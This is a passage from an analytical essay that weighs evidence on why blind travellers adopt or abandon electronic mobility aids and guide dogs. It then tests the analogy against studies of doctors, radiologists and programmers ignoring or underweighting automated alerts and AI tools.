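| Vibrating handle, alerts only for boxes straight ahead | 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 7% slower |
| Ultrasonic cane | 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 18% slower |
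| Smart glasses, indoors | 29 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 10% slower |
| Smart glasses, outdoors | 29 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 8% slower |

People walked more slowly with every one of these aids. Whether they also had fewer collisions depended largely on where the obstacles were. *The Cost of Knowing* reviewed earlier trials of canes with sensors and found that the sensors reduced collisions when some obstacles were above the cane's reach, but not when all of them were on the ground. In the paper's own experiment, the handle had already vibrated for most of the boxes that people went on to hit.

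The smart glasses seem to be an exception, because collisions fell by half on the indoor route even with chairs and potted plants on the floor. But Gogate and colleagues counted a cane touching an object as a collision, so part of the fall may be fewer cane taps. The students also seem to have walked the indoor route with the cane alone first. A second measure, which recorded only whether a student hit an obstacle during a walk, rose outdoors from 0.1 to 0.6. Gogate and colleagues do not explain why the two measures disagree.

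Results from other trials vary just as widely. In *Low-Cost Ultrasonic Range Improvements for an Assistive Device*, 20 totally blind cane users averaged 4.5 collisions without an ultrasonic aid and less than one with it. In *Enhancing navigation and obstacle avoidance with a vibrotactile device*, 25 people had no fewer collisions and walked no faster with a vibrating aid than with the cane, although with the aid they steered around obstacles earlier and touched fewer of them with the cane. Most of these samples are small, and *Functional performance comparison of long cane and secondary electronic travel aids* (2024) had only seven participants.

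Most aids therefore provide a real but narrow benefit, largely by warning of things at waist or head height. Pittet and colleagues cite a survey of over 300 blind and visually impaired people in which 13% injured their heads at least once a month. An aid could be well worth having for that group. The other 87% would have to carry and charge one for more than a month, on average, to prevent a single head injury, though it might also spare them some harmless bumps.

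A longer trial gives the best evidence that an aid can help in daily life. Mass Eye and Ear's *Wearable devices can reduce collision risk in blind and visually impaired people* (2021) describes how 31 people wore a camera on a strap at home for about a month, along with their usual cane or dog. The device switched at random between vibrating to warn of likely collisions and giving no warnings. According to Ophthalmology 360's *Wearable collision warning device helps visually impaired individuals*, the warnings reduced the median number of contacts by about a third, from 13.8 to 9.3. The working group had found this kind of evidence lacking in 1986, but it came 35 years later and applies to one device.

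### The time it takes to learn an aid

Inexperience may partly explain the slower walking in these trials. Participants in the NOA trial read the manuals at home for about an hour and then had 45 minutes of guided training. The participants in *Tom Pouce III, an Electronic White Cane for Blind People* had used that cane or an earlier version every day for 2 to 20 years. They walked as fast with it as with a plain cane, and they averaged 6.4 on an obstacle-avoidance test, compared with 1.6 with the plain cane. The researchers thought that beginners would need several months to reach a normal speed.

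Several months is a long time to practise with an aid, so this result supports the view that training puts people off. It also shows that some blind people keep using an electronic aid for decades. But the trial included only people who had stayed with the device, and anyone who had found it tiring after six months would probably have stopped. The results therefore show how an aid can help the people it suits, but can't be used to estimate how many such people there are.

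Few people get training in newer navigation aids. Of the 16 people who told Soltani and colleagues whether they had received such training, three had, and all of it was on phones and apps.

### Who uses electronic aids today

Bamdad, Günther and Darvishy (2026), in *Navigating Independence*, surveyed 42 visually impaired people from several parts of the world. Two of them used a smart cane, 28 used phone apps and ten used no digital navigation aid. With so few respondents, the true share of smart-cane users could be from about 1% to 16%. The survey was online and in English, so it probably missed many people who use little technology, and real uptake may be lower.

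Survey answers fit the rival explanation well. When Bamdad and colleagues asked which features mattered, 34 people chose ease of use and 27 chose low cost, while 22 chose low mental load. In written comments, respondents asked for discreet devices that would complement the cane instead of replacing it. People seem open to the idea of an aid. Most people in Soltani and colleagues' survey thought navigation devices could do a lot to expand their daily activities, although hardly any had used one.

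Phone apps are a rough test of the argument about cost. Most blind people who answer such surveys already own a phone, so an app costs them little or nothing extra, and its maker doesn't have to depend on sales to a few thousand blind customers. The apps have spread much further than the smart canes. But many of the apps help with finding a route, which a cane can't do, so their success may owe as much to usefulness as to price.

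Many electronic aids never reach customers. *Navigation Solutions for Blind and Visually Impaired Persons* (Belli, Barsocchi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 journal papers on navigation systems and rated how close each system was to use. It classed 60% as prototypes tested in simulated or controlled settings and 40% as being at an earlier stage. None was ready for the market. This is less surprising because the review covered research papers, and finished products are less likely to appear in journals as new systems. Still, only about 39% of the projects involved blind or visually impaired people in the design.

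Pittet and colleagues cite another review, in which only 29% of 140 studies of electronic aids included any blind or visually impaired participants. The EyeCane had blind testers and much favourable press, but WHYY reports that it was never widely adopted either. If a prototype stays in the laboratory, blind travellers have not rejected it, whether for its price or for its effect on touch. A count of failed inventions therefore exaggerates how often blind travellers have turned an aid down.

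### Competition for a hand, an ear or attention

Defenders of the displacement explanation reply that a secondary aid leaves the cane in place but can still compete with it for something the traveller needs. The Sonic Torch occupied the traveller's free hand, and sound signals may drown out echoes. In the survey by Soltani and colleagues, 7 of 19 people did not want to hold a phone while walking, partly because they needed their hands for a cane or a dog.

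An aid can even interfere with what a person feels through the cane. Four of the thirteen people who tried the BuzzClip found its vibrations too weak to tell apart from those coming up the cane. Some people in the survey by Soltani and colleagues worried that electronics in a cane's handle would cause the same problem. Daniel Kish, a blind teacher of echolocation and a co-author of that survey, told WHYY that batteries and sensors make a cane heavier and change its balance. He thinks a lighter touch gives more information. Ceylan accepts that smart canes are heavier but thinks some people would prefer the extra weight if it gave them more confidence.

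The cost in attention is the part of this reply that researchers have measured best. The team behind *The Cost of Knowing* fitted a formula to the walking speeds of their six visually impaired participants, in metres per second:

speed = 0.59 − 0.025 × (boxes touched with the cane) − 0.012 × (boxes signalled by vibration)

When the handle vibrated for any box it pointed at, people touched 2.5 boxes per walk on average and felt vibrations for 2.4. The formula gives 0.59 − 0.063 − 0.029, or about 0.50 m/s, which is the speed the researchers measured. The vibrations slowed people by about 0.03 m/s, roughly half as much as the touches did.

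People slowed briefly after a vibration, then sped up well before they reached the box. This suggests that they were working out what the signal meant, since a cautious walker would have stayed slow until they had passed the box. One participant compared the alerts to "the boy who cried wolf", because it was hard to tell which of them mattered. The researchers also cite someone who gave up a sensor cane because it reported too many things, such as walls, that the user could sense without it. This is one of the few first-hand accounts of why someone abandoned an aid, and it fits the reply well.

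The reply changes the displacement explanation, though. Its supporters first claimed that the aids took away what the cane gives through touch. Apart from the confusing vibrations and the extra weight, they now point to effort and distraction, which a buyer would weigh against the benefit just like the price. Someone who holds the rival view can accept nearly all of this, because a warning that takes attention and prevents no collision is an aid with a small benefit and one more drawback.

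If competition with the cane were the main problem, an aid that left the cane user's hands free and seldom gave a signal should have done well even at a high price. Russell's nearly silent, chest-mounted Pathsounder came close to this design but did not reach a broad market. Phone apps also fit this explanation poorly, because many blind people use them even though they often take up a hand or an ear.

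## Guide dogs and robots that take the cane's place

Guide dogs are a better test than electronic aids of what happens when something replaces the cane, because few electronic aids took the cane out of its user's hand. The handler holds a stiff harness, and the dog walks slightly ahead and steers round obstacles that the handler may never touch. In *Canes, Canines, and Choice*, Silverman, Amorosino and colleagues interviewed 31 people with guide dogs and nine cane users. One cane user described the cane as "obstacle detection" and the dog as an "obstacle avoider".

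People have kept using guide dogs despite losing the information they would feel through a cane, so that loss alone isn't enough to make people give up an aid. Modern guide dogs date from 1916, when a German doctor, Gerhard Stalling, noticed that a dog he had left with a blind patient seemed to be helping. Schools opened in Europe and the United States over the following decades, and by the end of 2021, 22,939 guide dogs were working worldwide. Of the 31 handlers, 16 had worked with at least two dogs, and ten of those with at least three. Guide dogs often retire after six to eight years, so these people chose another dog already knowing what it was like to travel without the cane's information.

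The study left out people who had gone back to the cane, so it can't be used to estimate how many handlers stay with dogs. A guide dog school funded the study.

Guide dogs also count against the rival explanation, at least if it rests on cost and effort. Zandi and colleagues cite one school that spends about $60,000 to breed, raise and train each dog. The school pays for this, but the handler still has to train with the dog, feed it, walk it and argue with drivers who refuse to carry it. People evidently accept a lot of trouble for a large benefit. The rival explanation is therefore stronger when it rests on the small benefit of most electronic aids.

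### What the handler still does

A guide dog steers its handler through the few metres ahead. It keeps a straight line, finds a way through crowds, and stops at kerbs and stairs so that the handler can feel for the edge with a foot. The handler has to know where they are, remember the route and tell the dog when to turn. The dog can't read a traffic light, so at a crossing the handler listens to the traffic and decides when to go, though a trained dog should refuse to step in front of a car.

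Guide dog handlers give up some control to the dog. Popular Science's *Robots can’t replace guide dogs* describes a Finnish study in which one owner recalled having to "relinquish control and trust the dog". Other owners had learned to do so gradually.

Heyes also reports that guide dog handlers admit to knowing almost nothing about what borders their routes. A cane user who follows a wall will notice a gateway or a hedge, while a dog takes its handler past both. Heyes suggests watching a cane user or a dog user try to post a letter, because travellers have to find things as well as avoid them.

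Some handlers see this loss as an advantage. Silverman and colleagues interviewed one handler, on a fourth dog, who liked not having to do "as much tactile interpretation" of the surroundings. We would expect the opposite from the displacement explanation. The cane users who had decided against a dog mostly talked about dog hair, unwanted attention from strangers and the work of looking after a dog. They may have valued touch too, but it was not among the main reasons they gave.

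Many guide dog handlers also keep a cane. Some use it to learn a new route before they take the dog along it. One handler, on the advice of a guide dog school, used a cane along with the dog in heavy snow to measure the height of snowbanks and judge where it was safe to cross. Others take the cane when they expect a ride-hailing driver to turn the dog away.

A dog also suits only some people. According to the American Foundation for the Blind's *The Role of Guide Dogs in 2022 and Beyond*, schools turn away applicants whose cane and route-finding skills are too weak, as well as those who don't walk enough to give a dog the regular work it needs to keep up its skills. The number of guide dogs is therefore small partly because some people who want one can't get one.

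### Accidents with a cane and with a dog

People might keep their guide dogs even if they would be safer with a cane. In *Watch Your Head, Mind Your Step*, Manduchi and Kurniawan looked for a difference in safety between dog and cane users in a late 2009 survey of 307 blind and legally blind people, nearly all of them in the United States. "Legally blind" here means having some useful sight but still meeting the legal definition of blindness.

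In their survey, 13% of respondents said they hit their heads on an unexpected obstacle at least once a month, which is the figure Pittet and colleagues cite, and 7% said they tripped and fell that often. About 23% of the head accidents had medical consequences, such as stitches or broken teeth. Most of the head accidents happened outdoors, and tree branches were the most common cause.

Manduchi and Kurniawan compared the 55% of respondents who used only a cane with the 38% who used a dog. They found no significant difference in head accidents (p = 0.425) or falls (p = 0.684). If the two groups had the same underlying rates, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 43% of the time for head accidents and 68% for falls.

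This doesn't prove that dogs and canes are equally safe. The groups had only about 170 and 117 people, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. About two-thirds of the dog group also used a cane, though possibly at another time in their lives. Respondents also answered from memory.

The groups differed in other ways that could have affected the result:

- **Sight.** Legally blind people made up 45% of the cane group and 35% of the dog group, and 18% of them had frequent head accidents, compared with 9% of the blind respondents. But if sight were all that mattered, these figures would give rates of about 13% for cane users and 12% for dog users, which is a small gap.
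- **Time spent travelling.** Dog users went out more often. If they had the same number of accidents over more trips, they had fewer per trip. However, people who went out more did not report more accidents in the survey as a whole.

The survey gives no sign that dog users hit their heads less often than cane users, although they should have if Heyes is right that guide dogs are quite good at avoiding objects at head height. There is also no sign that dog users fell more often, even though they lacked most of the information about the ground that a cane's tip provides. One of the main causes respondents gave for their falls was not paying attention to their surroundings or to the dog's warnings.

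### The GuideCane

Engineers have tried to copy what the dog does. In the 1990s Johann Borenstein and Iwan Ulrich, at the University of Michigan, built the GuideCane, a long handle attached to a small two-wheeled base with ultrasonic sensors. The user pushed it and indicated a direction with a thumb control. When the sensors detected an obstacle, a computer chose a clear path close to that direction and a motor steered the wheels. The user felt the handle swing and followed it.

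This spared users from having to interpret a tone or vibration before acting on it, as the earlier aids had required. The wheels also kept some contact with the ground. At a downward step, they would drop over the edge before the user reached it, and the user would feel the jolt through the handle. But the user couldn't check the ground to the left or right with the wheels, as they could by sweeping a cane, and the device was much heavier than a cane.

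The GuideCane remained a prototype, so blind travellers never had the chance to abandon it.

### Glide

Glide, made by the Seattle company Glidance, is a newer device of similar design. The company's founder, Amos Miller, lost most of his sight in his early twenties. The user pushes Glide, which steers and signals through the handle when to slow down. According to New Atlas, it has a depth camera with a 15 m range and short-range sensors for obstacles and drop-offs.

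Miller agrees with part of the displacement explanation. In *Can this robot help solve a guide dog shortage?* (Popular Science, 2024), he argued that people who lack confidence outdoors need something "physically connected to the ground" that guides them. But a device can roll on the ground without letting its user feel it. In *I Drove Glide*, a blind reviewer who tried a prototype indoors noted that the contours of the ground did not come through the handle as they do with a cane, though the floor was carpet over concrete and may have had few contours to feel.

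Sources disagree about whether Glide replaces the cane. Popular Science quotes Glidance calling it the "first self-guided primary mobility aid", which would mean it is safe to use alone. The Lighthouse for the Blind, an American non-profit whose staff tried a prototype, says it is designed to complement canes and dogs, not replace them. *I Drove Glide* suggests using Glide alone in familiar places and holding a cane in the other hand elsewhere.

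Stairs are the obvious difficulty. *It looks like Glide really is going to launch* (Charli-Jo, 2026) started a discussion in June 2026 among blind people who had ordered Glide or were considering it. Elena Brescacin pointed out that someone who lifts Glide to go down a long staircase gets no warning of where the stairs end. Another participant replied that Glidance had designed a clip for carrying a telescopic cane on the device. Several planned to take a spare cane. If most users do this, Glide will be another aid that people use with a cane.

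Glidance has delayed Glide's launch several times. In 2024 it expected to ship a test version that year, and Double Tap's *Mobility Aid Glidance Price Announced And Deposit Scheme Launched* gave a price of $1,499 plus a planned subscription. According to Charli-Jo, the first manufactured units were coming off the line in June 2026. Glidance's *Glide Demo Days & Events* lists 15-minute trials in American cities in October and November 2026, and the company was still inviting people to join a waiting list. It is unclear whether any ordinary customer uses Glide every day.

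There seems to be no independent test of how well Glide prevents collisions and falls. Glide's own designers ran *Exploring Levels of Control* (2023), a user study of an early version. Short demonstrations can't replace an independent test, because someone who tries the device for 15 minutes in a building they don't have to cross alone has little chance to discover what it misses.

Good sales of Glide might not settle the argument about touch. Miller says he is trying to help people who use neither a cane nor a dog, and there are many of them. *Exploring Levels of Control* cites an estimate that only 2% to 8% of blind and partially sighted Americans use a white cane. If Glide succeeds with people who don't, it will have replaced relying on a companion or staying at home, not using a cane. A fairer test would be whether experienced cane users go without the cane after six months with Glide.

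### Robot guide dogs

Other engineers have mounted the sensors on legged robots. *Guide dog versus robot dog* (Due, 2023) closely compares one such robot with a real dog. Due filmed a legally blind woman in Denmark walking the same outdoor route with her own guide dog and then with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. She carried a white cane on both walks. An operator steered Spot with a joystick and watched through its cameras, while the robot balanced itself and swerved when it came within about 30 cm of an obstacle.

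The woman knew that a 15 cm high wooden pallet and a parked cargo bike were somewhere on the pavement. At the pallet, the dog began to lead her round it over the grass. She pulled the dog back, found the pallet with her cane, and then let the dog lead her round it. The dog reacted to the bike from about three metres away by slowing down and stepping in front of her. She searched with the cane until it hit the bike, then followed the dog past it.

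With Spot, the operator told her that the pallet was coming and walked the robot over it. Spot ended up at an angle, and the stiff harness turned her with it, so she came down sideways and cried out. A dog responds when its handler hesitates, but Spot could not sense this through the harness. At the bike, it turned sharply and pulled her onto the grass. This time she held the cane still and followed.

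The same woman checked the dog's choices with her cane but hardly checked the robot's. Due suggests that she trusted the operator, who could see the path and talk to her. She also knew the route better with the robot, because she had already walked it with the dog. Due concludes that a robot could not replace a guide dog, but one woman and two obstacles are too little evidence for such a general claim, and the robot was not acting alone. Popular Science's account leaves out the operator and makes the walk over the pallet sound like Spot's own mistake.

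Robots have since become cheaper and more independent. In 2024 Miller said a four-legged guide that could climb steps would cost $75,000. *Robotic guide dogs light the way for China's visually impaired* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that by late 2026 researchers at the Canadian institute Mila had built a four-legged guide called Milo for less than $2,000, though it doesn't mention stairs. In Suzhou, China, a school for children with visual and hearing disabilities uses a robot called Xiaosu, and residents can book one of several dozen others through an app. China has about 400 guide dogs for 17.3 million visually impaired people, or one for every 43,000, so most people who book a robot could never have had a dog.

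Nearly everything known about how well these robots work comes from their makers. The head of Xiaosu's development team says the robot accurately identifies steps, vehicles and pedestrians. *China unveils first wheeled-legged guide robot, with 99% indoor obstacle avoidance rate* (Shen and Zhang, 2026) reports another company's figures for Xiaoyuan, a robot that can also climb stairs. The company puts its success rate at at least 99% indoors and 96% outdoors.

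Even at those rates, a robot could fail more than once on a single walk, because a pedestrian meets many obstacles. If a walk includes 50 obstacles and the robot avoids each one with a probability of 0.96, independently of the rest, it will fail to avoid two on average, and the chance of a walk with no failures is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. How serious this is depends on what the company counted as an obstacle and on whether a failure means brushing against a hedge or falling down a flight of stairs.

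### How the aids compare

The table includes two aids that kept the cane, for contrast.

| Aid | Replaced the cane's contact with the ground? | Handled drop-offs? | Did people keep using it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide dog | Mostly, though some handlers also use a cane | Yes, by stopping | Yes, for about a century |
| Sonic Torch | Yes, when used alone | Poorly | Most of the men in one trial gave it up |
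| EyeCane, aimed at the floor | Yes | Not tested, but it missed most low steps | Unknown, since the trial lasted three hours |
| GuideCane | Partly, because its wheels touched the ground | By dropping over the edge ahead of the user | Never on sale |
| Glide | Partly, for the same reason | It has sensors for them, but no independent test | Too early to tell |
| Robot guide dogs | Yes, when used alone | Some makers say so | Too early to tell |
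| Laser Cane | No | Yes, with its tip and a laser beam | Some did, but it went off the market |
| Miniguide | No | No, the cane had to find them | Some did, but few people bought such aids |

Six of these aids at least partly replaced the cane's contact with the ground, but only the guide dog and the Sonic Torch have been used for long enough, and by enough people, to show whether users would keep them. People kept using guide dogs but not the Sonic Torch. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of touch from the other differences between a dog and a device that makes sounds.

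The first claim in the argument from the cane to AI was that blind travellers abandoned the electronic aids that replaced the cane. This is roughly true of the Sonic Torch, but false or premature for the other devices, which people either never had the chance to adopt or have only just been able to.

The second claim was that people abandoned these aids because the aids displaced touch. The guide dog shows that displacing touch is not enough to make people give up an aid. A defender could object that a dog makes up for the lost touch in ways no sonar could, because it is a companion and can see. That is probably right, but it means that something other than touch can make up for its loss.

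It is more defensible to claim only that a replacement fails when it does the cane's job worse than the cane. The Torch left its user to listen for kerbs, and the EyeCane missed most low steps. Guide dogs stop at kerbs, and their handlers don't seem to have more accidents than cane users. The claim holds only if "the cane's job" means getting someone along the pavement without a fall or a collision. If the job also included helping them find walls and gateways, the dog would do it worse than the cane and, by this claim, should have failed.

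The narrower claim can easily become circular, because anyone can decide after a device fails that it must have done the job badly. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how many drop-offs and obstacles people miss with a new device and with a cane before seeing who keeps using the device. Nobody seems to have done both for the same device.

It also gives up most of what made the displacement explanation distinctive. An aid that does the cane's job worse leaves its user worse off, so supporters of the rival explanation would also expect people to reject it. Touch still matters on this view, because it lets a cheap stick find a kerb that an expensive sensor may miss. But if a device found kerbs as reliably by other means, the loss of touch would not make people reject it, though its price or weight still might.

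## The prediction that people will ignore AI tools that get in their way

One prediction drawn from the cane is that skilled people will drop an AI tool that interrupts their own checking or repeats what they would have found anyway. The cane with a vibrating handle had the second fault, because it often signalled boxes that the tip was about to touch.

Workers rejected automation long before the current AI tools. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See cite paper mills where some operators refused to use automated controllers. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse" and named false alarms as a common cause. They put much of the blame on how designers set up the alarms. They also warned that large differences between people make it hard to predict who will use a tool.

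### How false alarms lead to disuse

An alarm goes off when a measurement passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but also causes more false alarms. Designers tend to set it low, because a missed hazard may kill someone while a false alarm seems to waste only a few seconds. Parasuraman and Riley pointed out that designers often do this without considering the base rate, which is how common the hazard is.

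Suppose that 1 case in 100 contains a real hazard, and that a tool flags 90% of the hazards and 10% of the safe cases. Among 1,000 cases:

- 10 contain a hazard, and the tool flags 9 of them;
- 990 are safe, and the tool flags 99 of them.

The user gets 108 alerts, of which 9 are real, or 1 in 12. In general, if *p* is the base rate, *d* the share of hazards detected and *f* the share of safe cases flagged, then

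share of alerts that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

If the hazard is ten times rarer, only 1 alert in 112 is real. If the designers instead cut false alarms from 10% of safe cases to 1%, almost half the alerts are real.

A tool with eleven false alarms for every real one can still be useful. Someone with no other way of checking could look at the 108 flagged cases, skip the other 892, and find nine of the ten hazards.

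The same tool helps an expert much less if the expert already checks all 1,000 cases and finds nine of the ten hazards unaided. If the tool's misses are independent of the expert's, it has a 90% chance of flagging the one hazard the expert missed. The expert therefore reads 108 alerts to find, on average, 0.9 more hazards, which is 120 alerts per extra hazard. The real number is probably higher, because cases that are hard for the expert are often hard for the tool too.

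This is the best reason to expect experts to give up on a tool sooner than beginners do. Whether they should also depends on what the tool finds. At ten seconds each, 120 alerts take 20 minutes, which is little time to spend finding a tumour but a lot for a spelling mistake.

People don't seem to do this sum. In a 1995 experiment, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. The students tended to respond about as often as the alarms were true. Someone who did the same with the tool in the example would respond to 1 alert in 12. Unless they could tell which alerts were real, they would ignore most of the real ones.

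### Doctors who override alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may interact badly, and in most systems the doctor can dismiss the warning with a click. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites research in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems*, a 2024 meta-analysis, also found that doctors override most of these alerts.

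The 2025 review also describes a large academic hospital whose new software produced an average of 48 alerts per patient admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of the alerts clinically insignificant, which left about 1 in 12 worth reading, much as in the example above. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to give 75% fewer alerts, which doctors accepted more readily.

The danger is that doctors will miss the few alerts that matter. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so doctors dismiss a true alert without taking it in.

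However, doctors who override an alert may still act on it, so an override rate of 87% doesn't mean that they ignored 87% of the alerts. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) covers 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode 742 of them, or 59.6%, and chose a reason from a list. In 283 cases they said they would measure the blood pressure again, in 188 that they would review the patient's chart, and in 179 that they would talk to the patient. If they did, the alert prompted a check, which isn't disuse. But some doctors may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

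Most alerts of this kind come from fixed rules, such as a list of drug pairs, rather than a trained model. They are good evidence of how skilled people react to frequent interruptions, but weaker evidence of how those people react to AI.

### Doctors who give AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested AI predictions on 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability of each abnormality. For some readings they also saw the AI's probability, the patient's clinical history, or both. Agarwal and colleagues scored the estimates against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

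The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The clinical history improved their accuracy slightly.

To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They worked with odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Their formula was roughly

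log(final odds) = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists give a weight of 0.26 to the AI's prediction and 0.88 to their own assessment, where 1 is full weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI's prediction is new evidence that should multiply the odds by ten. With full weights, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.5, a probability of 71%. With the estimated weights, the odds rise to about 0.54, a probability of 35%.

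This underweighting is a partial form of disuse, but it can't fully explain why the AI failed to help. A radiologist who made only this mistake would still adjust their estimate in the right direction, though not far enough, and would gain a little. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as entirely new, even though they had looked at the same X-ray and their own estimates already included part of that evidence. As a result, the AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was unsure.

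Radiologists who ignored the tool would not have suffered that harm. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two sources better, a hospital should give most cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, argued for a similar division of work in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol. In a Radiological Society of North America press release (RSNA, 2025), he described the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

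Other experiments have found that people give AI too little weight. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants relied on their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, tested whether labelling a result "AI" changes how doctors respond to it. They gave 372 Danish primary care doctors written cases of possible urinary infection, followed by a test result. They told some doctors that the result was an AI prediction and others that it came from a dipstick, the usual quick urine test. Both had the same accuracy, but the doctors changed their minds 41% less in response to the AI. About a third of them largely ignored it.

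This disuse differs somewhat from the kind that the cane suggests. The AI in the experiment did not interrupt other work with false alarms, and it duplicated the doctors' own checks no more than the dipstick did. The doctors who ignored it used less technology in their clinics but treated patients in much the same way as the others. They may have distrusted AI or just known the dipstick better.

### What happened to disuse in a real hospital

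Experiments with written cases or old X-rays are too short to show whether skilled people stop using a tool after long experience with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) follows 389 radiologists across more than 117,000 scans in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for finding blood clots in the lungs.

In the first year the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. If experts generally tire of tools that check what they already check, the rate should have risen. The researchers note that the radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or may have begun to defer to it too easily.

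The tool's design probably helped, because it moved flagged scans to the top of the radiologist's queue and showed where the suspected clot was. Its alerts also seem to have been mostly correct. Radiologists agreed with 84% of them over the whole period, far more than 1 in 12.

Some radiologists rejected about half of the flagged clots even after years of use. A rejection isn't necessarily disuse, since the AI may have been wrong. The researchers therefore also recorded how often radiologists moved the mouse over the alerts. The least engaged group did this for 8% of alerts and the most engaged for 45%, yet both agreed with the AI on 81% of flagged clots, compared with 91% for the group in between. The most engaged radiologists were probably checking the alerts and disagreeing with some. The least engaged may have been ignoring them, which looks more like disuse.

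### Programmers and automated code review

Programmers usually have a colleague read a proposed change, called a pull request, before it goes into the shared program. AI tools now comment on these changes too. Programmers are skilled, have their own ways of checking, and can often dismiss a comment without giving a reason. If the prediction is right, many of the AI tools' comments should go unanswered.

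*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) collected 54,713 comments that three AI tools had left in 341 open-source projects. Programmers marked 72.9% of the comments from Copilot as resolved, 67.2% of those from Cursor and 54.8% of those from Codex. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply, so programmers neither resolved nor answered about 27% of all the comments.

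The true share of ignored comments could be higher or lower. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a discussion can be closed without the problem being fixed, so some of the "resolved" comments may have led to no change. But Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that in 114 of them the programmer had accepted the advice without marking the comment as resolved.

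Those discussions also show why programmers rejected comments. In 112 cases the programmer had written the code that way on purpose, often for a project-specific reason that the tool had no access to. In another 67 the comment was wrong. Programmers were less likely to act on long, complicated comments, and more likely to act on those with a suggested edit they could apply directly. This fits the idea that people drop advice when it takes effort to use.

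A survey inside a large software company gives little support to the idea that people generally ignore AI tools. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 2,590 developers, collected in July and August 2026. 82% of the developers had used AI to review code, and most of those used it for at least half of their reviews. Among the developers who answered a question about AI comments on the changes they reviewed, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid and only 4% mostly ignored them.

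The same developers reported that other people often ignored AI comments. Of these developers, 45% said that at least half the time they saw AI comments that the code's author had not engaged with. People may be reluctant to admit that they ignore a tool their employer has paid for, or authors may ignore more comments than reviewers do.

Many developers also had problems with the AI at least half the time: 54% said it missed important issues, 53% that its comments were too long or complex, and 42% that it nitpicked. Yet 78% thought AI had made their reviews better, and 4% thought it had made them worse. These are self-reports, and using AI for review was not associated with less trouble keeping up with the amount of code. Only about 9% of the developers invited took part, and the company encourages its staff to experiment with AI, so the figures are weak evidence about workplaces in general.

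When a tool annoyed these developers, they often changed how they used it instead of dropping it. One had let an AI reviewer post comments automatically until colleagues complained that it was far too wordy, and now runs it privately and passes on only the useful comments. In the survey, 11% had scaled back AI review after complaints or seen others do so. People walking with a long cane had little room for this kind of compromise, because they can't put off a vibration until a quieter moment.

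### Computer-aided mammography

A tool can also stay in use for decades without helping. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. US regulators approved it in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to pay extra for scans that used it. By 2015 clinics used it on nearly all mammograms, according to Imaging Technology News (2015), at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

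From the false-alarm calculation, one would have expected a different history. In the largest study of the software, by the radiologist Constance Lehman and colleagues, there were about 5 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. At that rate, a tool that flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy scans is correct for about 1 in 23 of the scans it flags.

Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with the software and 129,807 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The ASCO Post reports that sensitivity (the share of cancers found) and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) were no different with the software. Radiologists did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, when they used the software, but some of these cases would never have become dangerous. The study was not a randomised trial, so other differences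 between the clinics could have hidden a small benefit. But its results agreed with a 2008 meta-analysis of ten studies, cited in AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*, in which the software led radiologists to call back more women for further tests without finding significantly more cancers.

Insurance payments probably explain much of this. A clinic that switched the software off would have lost income, whatever its radiologists thought of the marks. The family physician Joshua Fenton argued in a 2015 editorial that Medicare should stop paying for the software. Newer AI systems for reading mammograms have done better in trials.

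It is less clear whether the history counts against disuse by the radiologists themselves. Clinics could have billed for the software while their radiologists mostly ignored its marks, which would explain why accuracy stayed the same. But the extra callbacks in the 2008 meta-analysis suggest that at least some radiologists acted on the marks. The history does show that sales and usage figures can't rule out disuse, since they record whether a tool was on, not whether anyone heeded it.

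### When disuse is likely

The evidence supports a narrower prediction, that people are likely to leave a tool unused when they already have a good method, are free to choose, and immediately feel the consequences of a bad alert.

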